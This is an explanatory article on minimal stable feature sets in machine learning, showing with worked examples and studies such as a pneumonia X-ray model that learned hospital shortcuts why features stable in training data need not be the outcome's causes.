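# Minimal stable feature sets, and why features stable in training may not be causes

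## The setting: predictors, environments and causes

A predictive model estimates an outcome from measured variables, called features. For example, it might estimate whether a patient has pneumonia from the pixels of a chest X-ray. Feature selection means choosing which features the model may use. One way to choose is to look for a *minimal stable set*, the smallest set of features that contains all the information about the outcome available in the training data. Model builders hope that this set will consist of the outcome's causes, and that a model restricted to causes will keep working in places and years that the training data did not cover. Whether this hope is justified depends on how the data arose and on what "stable" means.

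### A pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai, and scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the NIH and Mount Sinai, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

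The likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH images. On a mixture of the two, a model can do well just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients only by their hospital's average pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified it for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, visible in the corner of the image, though most other regions would also have been enough to identify the hospital.

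The headline figure overstated how well the model detected pneumonia, even at the two original hospitals. The same model scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone, so its ability to read lungs did not collapse in Indiana. It only lost the advantage it had gained from sorting patients by hospital. To test whether relying on that advantage reduced its accuracy elsewhere, the team built artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients with the same overall pneumonia rate, 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. With a rate of 5% at each, the AUC was 0.739 at the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was 0.899 at the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The lower Indiana score does suggest real harm, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals of the two Indiana figures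 overlap.

Such drops are common in radiology. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms, of which 81% were less accurate on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* also reports large drops for models trained on images from a single region, so collecting the data that way does not obviously solve the problem.

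In hindsight, the pneumonia network should have kept the shadows in the lungs and dropped the token. But the token improved the training score, so the score gave no reason to drop it. Which features should a model keep?

### Distributions, environments and the best prediction

X denotes the features and Y the outcome. The training data are a finite sample from a joint distribution of X and Y, called the *training distribution*. This distribution specifies how often each combination of features and outcome occurs.

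An *environment* is one setting with its own joint distribution of X and Y, such as a hospital, a year or an experimental condition. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows. In one country 80% of the cows might stand on green pasture, and in another 90%. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but the small difference in its strength is a clue that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Practitioners often lose this clue by shuffling all their examples together before splitting them into training and test data, which makes the two sets alike but removes the record of where each example came from. In the pneumonia study, the NIH and Mount Sinai were two training environments whose data were pooled to train the network, and Indiana was a new environment.

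The *conditional expectation* E[Y|X = x] is the average outcome among all cases whose features equal x. If Y is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise, it is the share of such patients who have pneumonia. It matters here because it is the best possible prediction under the *mean squared error* (MSE), the average squared distance between prediction and outcome. For any prediction rule f,

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²].

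The rule f appears only in the last term, which falls to zero when f(X) = E[Y|X]. The other term is noise that no rule using only X can remove. *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that the same rule is also optimal for binary cross-entropy, a common loss for yes-or-no outcomes. The rule is optimal under one distribution. In another environment, the average outcome at the same x may differ, and the old rule is then no longer optimal.

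### Two ways in which an environment can differ

The joint distribution of features X and outcome Y can be written as P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), where P(X) describes how often each combination of features occurs and P(Y|X) is the distribution of the outcome given those features. *Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. Xu and colleagues also require the new environment to have the same support as the training environment, meaning that the same combinations of features can occur in both.

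*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) stresses that the relations among features may change arbitrarily under covariate shift. A feature can therefore lose its correlation with the outcome even though P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose that the probability of pneumonia depends only on lung shadows, and that the metal token happens to appear with the shadows in training. In a hospital where the token appears independently of the shadows, it is no longer correlated with pneumonia, but the probability of pneumonia given both features is unchanged.

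A change in P(Y|X) is more serious, because even a predictor that learned E[Y|X] perfectly in training may now be wrong. P(Y|X) can change even if the disease does not. Zech and colleagues labelled the Mount Sinai images more liberally than the other sources had labelled theirs, counting an image as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Two identical images could therefore get different labels at different hospitals.

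It can be hard to tell which kind of shift has happened. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the share of patients who set off a daily alert from a sepsis model rose from 9% to 21% within six weeks around the first COVID-19 cases in 2020. (Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection.) If the model stayed the same, P(X) must have changed, because the alerts depend only on the features. A count of alerts cannot show whether P(Y|X) changed as well.

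### Causes, effects and their relatives

Distributions describe what occurs together. To speak about causes one needs *structural equations*, which Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, writes with an arrow in place of the equals sign:

v ← f(parents of v, noise).

The value of v results from the values of its parents and a noise term that stands for everything left out. Causation runs only from the parents to v. In Cho's example, the force of a push determines where a book on a desk ends up, but moving the book does not alter the force of the push.

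A joint distribution does not determine the direction of causation. Suppose X1 is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y ← X1 + independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. In a second model, Y is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, and X1 ← Y/2 + independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1/2. In both models, X1 has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. Means, variances and covariance fully determine a joint Gaussian distribution, so the two models have the same one, and no amount of data drawn from it can tell them apart. Only an intervention can distinguish them. Setting X1 to 3 raises the mean of Y to 3 in the first model and leaves Y unchanged in the second.

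The *direct causes* of Y are the variables in the equation that generates Y. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables we include. Cho asks why we name smoking as the cause of lung cancer, and not a genetic mutation or a farmer's decision to grow tobacco. If smoking causes cancer only through a mutation, and we include the mutation as a variable, then the mutation is the direct cause and smoking is an indirect one.

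An *effect* of Y is a variable whose equation includes Y, directly or through other variables. Effects can be excellent predictors of Y. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so they appear in many X-rays of collapsed lungs. A network that relies on the tube will do well on those images, but may miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet.

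The same problem seems to have affected a widely deployed sepsis model, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records. Its predictors included antibiotics, which doctors give because they already suspect an infection. Jenna Wiens, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicions. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan researchers found 0.63 when they used a different definition of sepsis and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

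It is unclear how much of the gap was due to antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list antibiotics as one of several possible reasons for the model's poor results outside Epic's own tests. They also found that a second version did better at all four health systems they studied. But Epic had changed the type of model and each site had tuned the new version to its own records, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any single predictor.

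A *spouse* of Y is another cause of one of Y's effects, and it can help predict Y when that effect is also known. Suppose Y is sepsis, and a hospital gives antibiotics both to treat sepsis and before operations. A planned operation may be unrelated to sepsis, in which case it would not help predict sepsis on its own. But once the model knows that the patient has had antibiotics, a planned operation lowers the probability of sepsis because it provides another explanation for the antibiotics.

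A *hidden common cause* influences both a feature and Y but is missing from the data. In the pneumonia study, the hospital is roughly such a cause. Neither the token nor pneumonia causes the other, but the hospital determines which token appears in the image, which patients come in and how their images are labelled. A network that receives only pixels has no separate record of the hospital, so the token serves as a proxy for it.

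### Two meanings of "stable"

Researchers call features stable in two senses that are easy to confuse. Xu and colleagues call a set of features stable if, under a single distribution, the expectation of Y given that set equals the expectation of Y given all the features. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), a feature is stable if the distribution of Y given that feature is the same in every environment.

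A set of features can be sufficient under one distribution without being constant across several, and vice versa. For example, if the overall rate of a disease is the same in every environment, the empty set gives a prediction that never changes but is nearly useless. It is safer to call a set *stable* when it is sufficient under one stated distribution, and *invariant* when the distribution of Y given the set stays the same across a stated collection of environments.

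### An example with three variables

A small system is enough to bring out the difference:

- X1 has mean 0 and variance 1
- Y = X1 + e
- X2 = aY + h

The noise terms e and h have mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent of each other and of X1. All variables are Gaussian. X1 is the only direct cause of Y, and X2 is an effect of Y. The number a may differ between environments. For example, Y could be the severity of an infection, X1 the patient's exposure to it and X2 the amount of antibiotics given, all measured from their averages, so values can be negative. Then a measures how strongly a hospital's prescriptions depend on the severity of the infection, with a = 0 meaning that they do not depend on it.

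This system closely resembles one that Arjovsky and colleagues use, but in theirs the environment changes the variance of the noise. The system here leaves out spouses and hidden common causes, except that h stands for whatever else affects prescriptions.

Both kinds of shift can occur in it. By Bayes' rule, and because X2 depends on X1 only through Y,

P(Y|X1,X2) is proportional to P(Y|X1) · P(X2|Y).

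Neither factor on the right involves the distribution of X1, so P(Y|X) stays the same if a new hospital's patients have more exposure and nothing else differs. This is covariate shift. But P(X2|Y) depends on *a*, so P(Y|X) is different at a hospital with other prescribing habits, even though the infection arises in the same way.

### Three sets that need not agree

Three different sets of features can each be mistaken for "the right features". The equations determine the set of *direct causes*, which in the example is {X1} for every value of a.

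The *minimal stable set* is the smallest set of features that gives the same conditional expectation of Y as all the features do. It depends only on the training distribution, so someone who knew that distribution perfectly could find the set without knowing anything about causes. Two causal systems with the same joint distribution therefore have the same minimal stable set, even if their arrows point in opposite directions. Because a helps to shape the distribution, changing a could in principle change the set.

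The *estimated stable set* is the set of features a procedure returns from a finite sample. For example, an analyst might run a regression on 500 patients and keep each feature whose coefficient exceeds some threshold. A different sample of 500 patients, or a different threshold, could give a different set. The procedure may drop a feature that matters a little or keep one that doesn't matter.

To claim that an algorithm has found the causes is therefore to claim both that the estimated set matches the minimal stable set of the training distribution and that this minimal stable set matches the direct causes. More data and better procedures help with the first claim, but more data from the same distribution don't help with the second unless one adds assumptions about the equations, as the reversible pair of Gaussian variables shows. The pneumonia network's problem was of the second kind. Zech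 and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises accidents of its sample and then does badly on new data from the same source. Their network did very well on new images from the NIH and Mount Sinai, because the link between hospital and pneumonia was a real property of the distribution it had learned.

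## Stable sets and the minimal stable set under one training distribution

A set S of features is stable, as Xu and colleagues use the word, if

E[Y|S] = E[Y|X],

under one stated distribution, which will be the training distribution unless another is named. A stable set is *minimal* if none of its proper subsets is stable.

The three-variable example shows how to check the definition. There Y = X1 + e and X2 = aY + h, and the best prediction from both features is

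E[Y|X1,X2] = (X1 + aX2)/(1 + a²).

If a = 1, the formula reduces to (X1 + X2)/2. The best prediction is X1 from X1 alone and 2X2/3 from X2 alone. Neither equals (X1 + X2)/2, so {X1, X2} is the only stable set and therefore the minimal one. The mean squared error is 1 with X1 alone, 2/3 with X2 alone and 1/2 with both. If a = 0, the formula reduces to X1, so {X1} and {X1, X2} are both stable and {X1} is minimal.

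### Why a stable set stays optimal under covariate shift

Stable sets are defined using only the training distribution, but Xu and colleagues relate them to test performance in Theorem 3.1. If the test distribution differs from the training distribution only by covariate shift, and the support is unchanged, then a set is optimal on the test data exactly when it is stable in training. "Optimal" means that a model using only this set can reach the best possible score. The theorem assumes that the learner can approximate any conditional expectation and that the score is best only when the model predicts E[Y|X], as with mean squared error.

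The argument takes a few steps:

1. Suppose S is stable in training. Then the average outcome at X = x depends only on the values s of the features in S. Call this average g(s).
2. Covariate shift leaves P(Y|X) as it was, so the average outcome at x is still g(s) in the test data. Because the support is the same, the test data contain no combination x that was impossible in training.
3. Now take all test cases with S = s. They may differ in their other features, and the mix may be quite unlike the mix in training. But every subgroup has the average g(s), so the whole group does too.
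4. The rule g therefore equals E[Y|X] in the test data, and no rule can do better.

Conversely, if S is not stable, some pairs of cases agree on S but differ in E[Y|X]. Such pairs also occur in the test data, and no rule that uses only S can predict both cases correctly.

An unstable set fails at step 3, as the earlier metal token example shows. Suppose the probability of pneumonia is 0.6 with lung shadows and 0.1 without them. If 90% of the training patients with a certain token have shadows, the probability of pneumonia given the token alone is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. In a hospital where only 20% of the patients with that token have shadows, it is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20.

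The full set X is always stable, so the theorem's guarantee applies to it as well as to the minimal set. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, dropping features would not improve accuracy. The case for the minimal set is practical, since real models learn imperfectly from finite data and may put weight on features they do not need.

Xu and colleagues tested this on simulated data with ten features, five of which determined the outcome apart from noise. They kept cases selectively, so that two of the other five features closely tracked the predictable part of the outcome. They trained small neural networks on 10,000 cases and tested them in ten environments. In five of these, the link between those two features and the outcome was reversed. When they added features in order of importance, the average error was lowest with exactly the five that determined the outcome.

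This was a covariate shift, and every combination of features had a positive probability. But in the training environment, a case with one of the two tracking features off by 1 was about 9,500 times less likely to be kept than a case with no gap. A network trained on 10,000 cases would have seen very few such cases, which probably explains why the full set did worse than the theorem suggests.

### When there is only one minimal stable set

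At least one minimal stable set always exists. The set of all features is stable, so we can start with it and remove features until any further removal would break stability. The result might depend on the order of removal.

Xu and colleagues rule this out in Theorem 3.2 by assuming a *strictly positive density*, which means that any values the features can take individually can also occur together. They consider this reasonable because data always contain some uncertainty. Under this assumption, there is exactly one minimal stable set, and the stable sets are exactly the sets that contain it.

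The minimal stable set is unique because the features common to two stable sets also form a stable set. For example, if {age, temperature} and {age, pulse} are both stable for predicting an infection, we can write the average outcome as a function of age and temperature, or as a function of age and pulse. If temperature changes while age and pulse stay fixed, the value of the second function stays the same, so the value of the first must too. Temperature therefore makes no difference, and age alone is enough. If there were two different minimal stable sets, their common features would form a smaller stable set, which contradicts minimality.

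This argument works only if every temperature is possible at every combination of age and pulse. If pulse and temperature always rose together, we could not change one while holding the other fixed.

The theorem also lets us find the minimal stable set with d comparisons instead of searching all 2^d subsets of the d features. A feature belongs to the minimal stable set exactly when dropping only that feature from the full set changes E[Y|X].

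### When one feature copies another

When a = 0 in the example, only exposure X1 helps predict the severity Y. Suppose the training hospital assigns patients to wards strictly by exposure, and the records contain a ward score W that equals X1 for every patient. Then E[Y|X1,W] = X1 = W, so {X1} and {W} are both minimal stable sets. Their intersection is the empty set, which isn't stable.

The shortcut of testing each feature by dropping it alone now fails. Dropping either X1 or W alone does no harm, but an analyst who therefore drops both loses all the information about Y.

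The training data also cannot show whether X1 or W is the cause, because the equations Y = X1 + e and Y = W + e produce the same distribution, as with the reversible pair of Gaussian variables. To find out, someone would have to move a patient to another ward without changing the exposure, or know how the hospital assigns wards.

The choice matters once W stops being a copy of X1. Suppose a new hospital assigns wards at random, so that W is independent of X1 but has the same variance. A model that uses X1 still has a mean squared error of 1, and a model that averages X1 and W has an error of 1.5. A model that uses only W has an error of 3, which is worse than the error of 2 from predicting the overall mean for everyone. This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.1, because the support has changed to include patients with different values of X1 and W, who were impossible in training.

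*Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (Statnikov and Aliferis, 2010) shows that two features can be interchangeable without being copies. The paper studies models that predict a disease or another trait from gene activity. In its example with three genes, {A, C} and {B, C} predict the trait equally well, and neither set contains a redundant gene. A is a cause of the trait, while B is correlated with it only through confounding. An algorithm that returns {B, C} would miss A, even with an infinite sample.

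In their example, A and B do not determine each other. This can happen if the trait depends only on whether A is 0, B is 0 exactly when A is 0, and otherwise each gene can be 1 or 2 regardless of the other. The value of either gene then shows whether A is 0. Positivity also fails here, because A = 0 never occurs with B = 1.

Statnikov and Aliferis ran their search algorithm on simulated data that closely resembled real gene measurements, and found many gene sets that tied for the best predictive accuracy. The number of these sets fell as the sample grew, as expected if small samples were making different sets look equivalent, but it stayed between 160 and 644 for samples of 4,500 to 30,000. This suggests that much of the ambiguity was a property of the distribution, although some of these sets may have been only nearly equivalent, which a finite sample cannot distinguish from exact equivalence.

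Two feature sets can be equally accurate without making the same predictions or being stable. In the three-variable example with a = 1/√2, about 0.71, X1 alone and X2 alone both have a mean squared error of 1. They give different predictions for the same patient, and neither is stable, because using both lowers the error to 2/3. *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* distinguishes tests that compare two models' predictions from tests that compare their losses. Comparing losses is enough when one set contains the other, because if the larger set doesn't reduce the squared error, the best prediction is the same for both.

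### The Markov boundary

Stable sets resemble a much older concept in statistics, the *Markov blanket*. A Markov blanket of Y is a set S of features such that Y is independent of all the other features given S. A *Markov boundary* is a Markov blanket with no smaller Markov blanket inside it, and strict positivity makes it unique too. A Markov blanket has to preserve the whole conditional distribution of Y, whereas a stable set only has to preserve its conditional mean.

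Two variables with the same distribution have the same mean, so every Markov blanket is a stable set. It follows that the minimal stable set is contained in the Markov boundary. (The sentence with which Xu and colleagues introduce this result has the first inclusion backwards, but their formula is right.)

They illustrate the difference with a feature that changes only the variance of the outcome. Call this feature Z, and let

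Y = X1 + g(Z) · e,

where X1, Z and e are independent standard Gaussian variables. For concreteness, let g(Z) be 1 when Z is negative and 3 when Z is positive. The mean of Y given both features is X1, so the minimal stable set is {X1}. The Markov boundary is {X1, Z}, because Z determines how far Y is likely to be from its mean.

Whether we need Z depends on what the prediction is for. Z cannot reduce the mean squared error, but it does affect the probability that a patient's severity will exceed the prediction by more than 3. That probability is about 0.1% if Z is negative and 16% if Z is positive. A hospital that plans its intensive-care beds with the minimal stable set would miss this difference. The minimal stable set also leaves out a direct cause, since Z appears in the equation for Y.

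Xu and colleagues see two advantages in the minimal stable set. It can be smaller than the minimal Markov blanket, and finding it does not require tests of conditional independence, which are notoriously difficult. They count binary classification among the tasks in which it can be smaller, but this seems to be a mistake. If Y is either 0 or 1, its mean is the probability that Y = 1, which determines the whole distribution. Every stable set is then a Markov blanket, so the two minimal sets coincide. They also coincide in the three-variable Gaussian example, where the variance of Y given the features is the same for every patient.

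### Features as functions of the data

Stable sets and Markov blankets both select from a fixed list of features. This suits a table of patient records better than an X-ray, where no single pixel means much and a neural network computes its own features from all of them. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, therefore allow a feature to be any function T(X) of the input. T is a *sufficient statistic* if knowing the rest of X adds nothing to what T reveals about the distribution of Y:

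P(Y|T,X) = P(Y|T).

A sufficient statistic is *minimal* if we can compute it from every other sufficient statistic, so it contains no detail beyond what prediction requires.

In the three-variable example with a = 1, the sum X1 + X2 is a minimal sufficient statistic. Given the sum, Y has a mean of half the sum and a variance of 1/2, whatever the two separate values are. The reduction goes further than a stable set can, but the result is harder to interpret causally, since a sum of exposure and antibiotics is neither a cause nor an effect of the infection. The three concepts give these results:

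| Concept | What it preserves | Three-variable example, a = 1 | Example with Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal stable set | Mean of Y | {X1, X2} | {X1} |
| Markov boundary | Distribution of Y | {X1, X2} | {X1, Z} |
| Minimal sufficient statistic | Distribution of Y | X1 + X2 | X1 and the sign of Z |

Zhou and colleagues compare the training distribution with an ideal one, in which every outcome occurs equally often with every misleading attribute. If the task were to tell cows from camels, both animals would appear on grass and on sand. Zhou and colleagues call the minimal sufficient statistic under the ideal distribution the robust features. As a counterpart to Theorem 3.1, they prove that if the two distributions differ only by covariate shift and have the same support, the minimal sufficient statistic learned in training is also minimal and sufficient under the ideal distribution.

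If the training support is smaller, their theorem guarantees only that the learned features are a function of the robust features on the training inputs. Suppose every cow in training stands on grass and every camel on sand. Then "Is it a cow?" and "Is there grass?" are the same function on the training images and differ only on images outside the training support. This is another form of the copied-feature problem. The minimal sufficient statistic is unique on the training data even when one feature copies another, but it can be extended to new inputs in several ways.

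In a synthetic task, Zhou and colleagues trained a network to predict a digit from a string of letters and numbers. The string had three to six chunks, each beginning and ending with a number. Each chunk contributed its second number minus its first if the difference was positive, and zero otherwise. The answer was the last digit of the total. In both training and testing, this rule fully determined the answer from the input.

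In one version, the second number of the last chunk was always larger in training. The network reached 99.9% accuracy on new strings of this kind, but only 14.7% when the second number was not larger. In another version, a special sequence of letters marked a chunk whose contribution alone gave the answer. Accuracy was 100% on new strings with the marker but 10.3% on ordinary strings, where guessing would give about 10%. The first network had missed part of the rule, and the second had learned the marker instead. P(Y|X) did not change in either case.

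The assumption of pure covariate shift is easy to justify in this task because the rule determines the answer. It is harder to justify for blurred photographs or ambiguous X-rays, because when the input leaves the outcome uncertain, changing how often an outcome occurs with a misleading attribute usually changes P(Y|X).

### Estimated stable sets

All of these concepts refer to a distribution that nobody observes directly. A stable set estimated from a finite sample may therefore not be stable.

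The three-variable example shows how large the error can be. If a = 0.05, prescriptions depend only slightly on severity, but the minimal stable set is still {X1, X2}, as it is for every a other than 0. Suppose an analyst with 500 patients runs a linear regression and keeps each feature whose coefficient is significant at the 5% level. The coefficient of X2 is about 0.05 and its standard error is about 0.045, so the analyst will keep X2 in only about one sample in five. With 50,000 patients, the analyst would almost always keep it.

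Mistakenly dropping X2 raises the mean squared error by only about 0.25% within the training distribution. Any dependence, however small, puts a feature in the minimal stable set, so membership doesn't measure how useful the feature is.

A near-copy of a feature can make the minimal stable set hard to identify from data, even when that set is unique. Let a = 0 again, and let the ward score W equal X1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The density is now strictly positive, and {X1} is the only minimal stable set. The true coefficients of X1 and W are 1 and 0, but in a regression on both with 500 patients, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.45. The coefficient of X1 is significant at the 5% level in only about three samples in five. The analyst would need about a hundred times as many patients to estimate it as precisely as if W were unrelated to X1.

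Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) use the same definition of the minimal stable set in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*. They point out that stable features are often strongly correlated with each other. Earlier methods that reweight the data to try to remove all correlations therefore need very large samples.

Sui, Liu and colleagues (2025) use "estimated" differently in *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification*, where they classify graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. If part of a graph gives the same expected label as the whole graph under the training distribution, they call that part "an estimated stable feature within the training data". The condition uses exact expectations rather than a sample, so this is what Xu and colleagues call a stable set, applied to graphs. Sui and colleagues' "minimal stable feature set" is one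 from which nothing can be removed without breaking the equality. The definition doesn't guarantee that there is only one such set.

Sui and colleagues then remark, without proof, that the minimal set equals the causal part of the data-generating process. In their introduction, they described minimal stable features as those that causally determine the label and keep the same relationship with it in every environment, but their formal definition refers to neither causes nor environments.

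They call the non-causal part of an estimated stable feature "stable-environmental features", and describe these as features that hardly respond to changes between the training environments. But the formal condition doesn't require this either, because adding any feature to a stable set leaves it stable. The non-causal part may therefore include features whose relationship with the label varies widely even within the training data.

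### Other losses and more than two classes

The definition of a stable set depends on the mean, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the mean is not always the right target. If the loss is the absolute error, the best prediction is the median, and a feature can change the median without changing the mean.

Suppose a patient's severity is X1 plus noise, and that for one group of patients the noise is +3 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. The noise has mean 0, so the best prediction under squared error is X1, the same as for patients whose noise is symmetric around 0. Under absolute error, predicting X1 for this group gives an average error of 1.5, while predicting X1 − 1 gives 1. Knowing the patient's group therefore improves predictions under absolute error but not under squared error. A Markov blanket would work for both losses, since it preserves the whole distribution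 of severity.

With more than two classes, the average label may have no meaning. If 0 stands for viral, 1 for bacterial and 2 for fungal pneumonia, an average of 1 could mean that the infection is certainly bacterial, or that it is equally likely to be viral or fungal. A laboratory test that separates these two situations leaves the average at 1, so the definition would exclude a very useful test. Renumbering the classes could also change the minimal stable set, even for the same patients.

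Xu and colleagues leave this case to future work. One natural fix is to replace the label with a yes-or-no variable for each class and require the equality to hold for all of them. The set then preserves the probability of every class, so it is a Markov blanket. The graph benchmarks of Sui and colleagues include tasks with three, four and ten classes, so their definition must be read in a similar way to apply to their own experiments.

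## When the minimal stable set is the set of direct causes

Sui and colleagues' claim that the minimal stable set is the causal part of the data-generating process is true of some systems and false of others. Xu and colleagues make a similar claim, but they specify the systems they have in mind. They divide the features X into two groups, S and V, and let

Y = f(S) + e, with e independent of X.

The features in S and the noise e determine the outcome. The features in V do not appear in the equation for the outcome, though they may be related to those in S in any way. Xu and colleagues state that in this case S is both the set of direct causes and the minimal stable set. They give no separate proof, but a short one exists.

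### The proof

We can assume that the noise has mean 0, because any other mean could be made part of f.

1. Since e is independent of X, its average is 0 whatever values the features take. Therefore E[Y|X] = f(S) + E[e|X] = f(S).
2. This average depends only on S, so E[Y|S] = f(S) as well, and S is stable.
3. Suppose some stable set T leaves out a member of S, for example the patient's age. Then f(S) = E[Y|T], so a change in age alone can never change f.
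4. But f depends on age, so two combinations of feature values exist that differ only in age and give different values of f. With a strictly positive density both can occur, which contradicts step 3.

Every stable set therefore contains S, which makes S the only minimal stable set.

The equation does not quite fit yes-or-no outcomes, because the noise then depends on S. If the probability of pneumonia is 0.6, the noise is either 0.4 or −0.6, and if the probability is 0.1, the noise is either 0.9 or −0.1. We can fix this by writing Y ← F(S, e), where e is independent of X but does not have to be an added term. S is still stable, and it is minimal if the mean of Y depends on each of its members.

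### What the result assumes

None of the four steps mentions the direction of causation. To conclude that S consists of causes, we need these assumptions:

- The equation is the one that generates Y, and not just a formula that fits the data.
- No feature is an effect of Y.
- No unmeasured cause of Y is related to any of the features. This rules out hidden variables that influence both Y and a feature.
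- Whether a case enters the data does not depend on Y, once we know the features.
- Each direct cause changes the mean of Y.
- The density of the features is strictly positive.

The phrase "e independent of X" contains several of these. Arjovsky and colleagues assume less in the main theorem about their method. They require the noise e to be independent only of the features with a constant relationship to Y, and allow the other features to correlate with it in any way. The three-variable example satisfies their condition but not the one used by Xu and colleagues, because e is independent of X1, while X2 depends on Y and therefore on e.

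### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

The models below show what happens when an assumption fails. In all of them, X1, X3, H, Z and the noise terms e, h and u are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. H is hidden, and in the fourth model the hospital does not record X1 either. As before, g(Z) is 1 when Z is negative and 3 when Z is positive.

| What goes wrong | Model | Best prediction of Y | Minimal stable set | Direct causes among the features |
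|---|---|---|---|---|
| An effect enters | Y = X1 + e, X2 = Y + h | (X1 + X2)/2 | {X1, X2} | {X1} |
| A spouse enters with it | Y = X1 + e, X2 = Y + X3 + h | (X1 + X2 − X3)/2 | {X1, X2, X3} | {X1} |
| A feature shares a hidden cause with Y | Y = X1 + H + e, V = H + u | X1 + V/2 | {X1, V} | {X1} |
| A proxy replaces an unmeasured cause | Y = X1 + e, W = X1 + u | W/2 | {W} | none |
| A cause alters only the variance | Y = X1 + g(Z) · e | X1 | {X1} | {X1, Z} |

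### Effects and spouses

The first model is the three-variable example with a = 1, where X1 is exposure, Y the severity of the infection and X2 the amount of antibiotics. Subtracting X1 from X2 leaves e + h. The two noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of their sum. The best guess of e is therefore (X2 − X1)/2, and

E[Y|X1,X2] = X1 + (X2 − X1)/2 = (X1 + X2)/2.

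Leaving out the antibiotics would raise the mean squared error from 1/2 to 1, so they belong to the minimal stable set even though they do not cause the infection.

Minimality removes redundant features, whether or not they are causes. Suppose the records also contained the pharmacy's bill, which depends only on the amount of antibiotics, and the patient's occupation, which affects the infection only through exposure. Once we know X1 and X2, neither adds any information about Y, so minimality would remove both. It would drop occupation, an indirect cause of the infection, but keep the amount of antibiotics, which is an effect of it.

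Causes do not necessarily get more weight than effects either. An accurate effect improves the prediction more when the causes determine less of the outcome. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the example, one environment has a variance of 10 for both X1 and the noise in Y. The best prediction there gives the cause, X1, a weight of 1/11 and the effect, X2, a weight of 10/11. Using only X1 would raise the error from about 0.91 to 10.

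The minimal stable set can even contain no causes. In a simulation in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and both features are noisy copies of Y. In one training environment, one feature matches Y 95% of the time and the other 75%. If both features are 1, the probability that Y = 1 is about 98%. If only the more accurate one is 1, the probability is about 86%. Both features therefore belong to the minimal stable set, though neither causes Y.

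The second model adds planned operations, X3, which also lead to antibiotics. The operations are unrelated to the infection, so X3 has no correlation with Y. But subtracting X3 from X2 leaves the part of the antibiotics that the operations don't account for, which lowers the mean squared error from 2/3 to 1/2. An analyst who screened features one by one for correlation with Y would discard X3, although it belongs to the minimal stable set. Without X2 in the records, X3 wouldn't help predict Y and would drop out of the set.

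### Hidden causes and proxies

In the third model, H could be an unmeasured weakness of the immune system that makes infections more severe and also causes a rash, V. The best guess of H from the rash is V/2, so including V lowers the mean squared error from 2 to 1.5. Treating the rash would not help against the infection, because the rash is neither a cause nor an effect of the infection. If a laboratory test measured H, the rash would be redundant and would no longer belong to the minimal stable set.

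In the fourth model, the hospital never recorded exposure but assigned patients to wards partly based on it. The ward score W then takes the place of exposure. No procedure that selects from the recorded features could return the true cause, because it isn't among them.

Measurement error leads to a milder version of this problem. Suppose the hospital does record exposure, as M, but with an error of variance 1. The best prediction is now (M + W)/3, with a mean squared error of 4/3, compared with 3/2 using either feature alone. The ward score improves the prediction only because M is an imperfect measurement of exposure. Since few measurements are perfect, even a data set that seems to include every cause may have proxies in its minimal stable set.

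### Selected patients, and a cause that drops out

How cases enter the data can also create a predictor. Suppose 10% of a town's residents have a serious infection and, independently, 10% have a broken leg. The hospital admits everyone who has either condition and no one else. Then 10% of patients with a broken leg have the infection, compared with all patients without one, since they would not have been admitted otherwise. If a broken leg is the only feature in the records, it is the minimal stable set for predicting infection, although neither condition causes the other and they share no cause.

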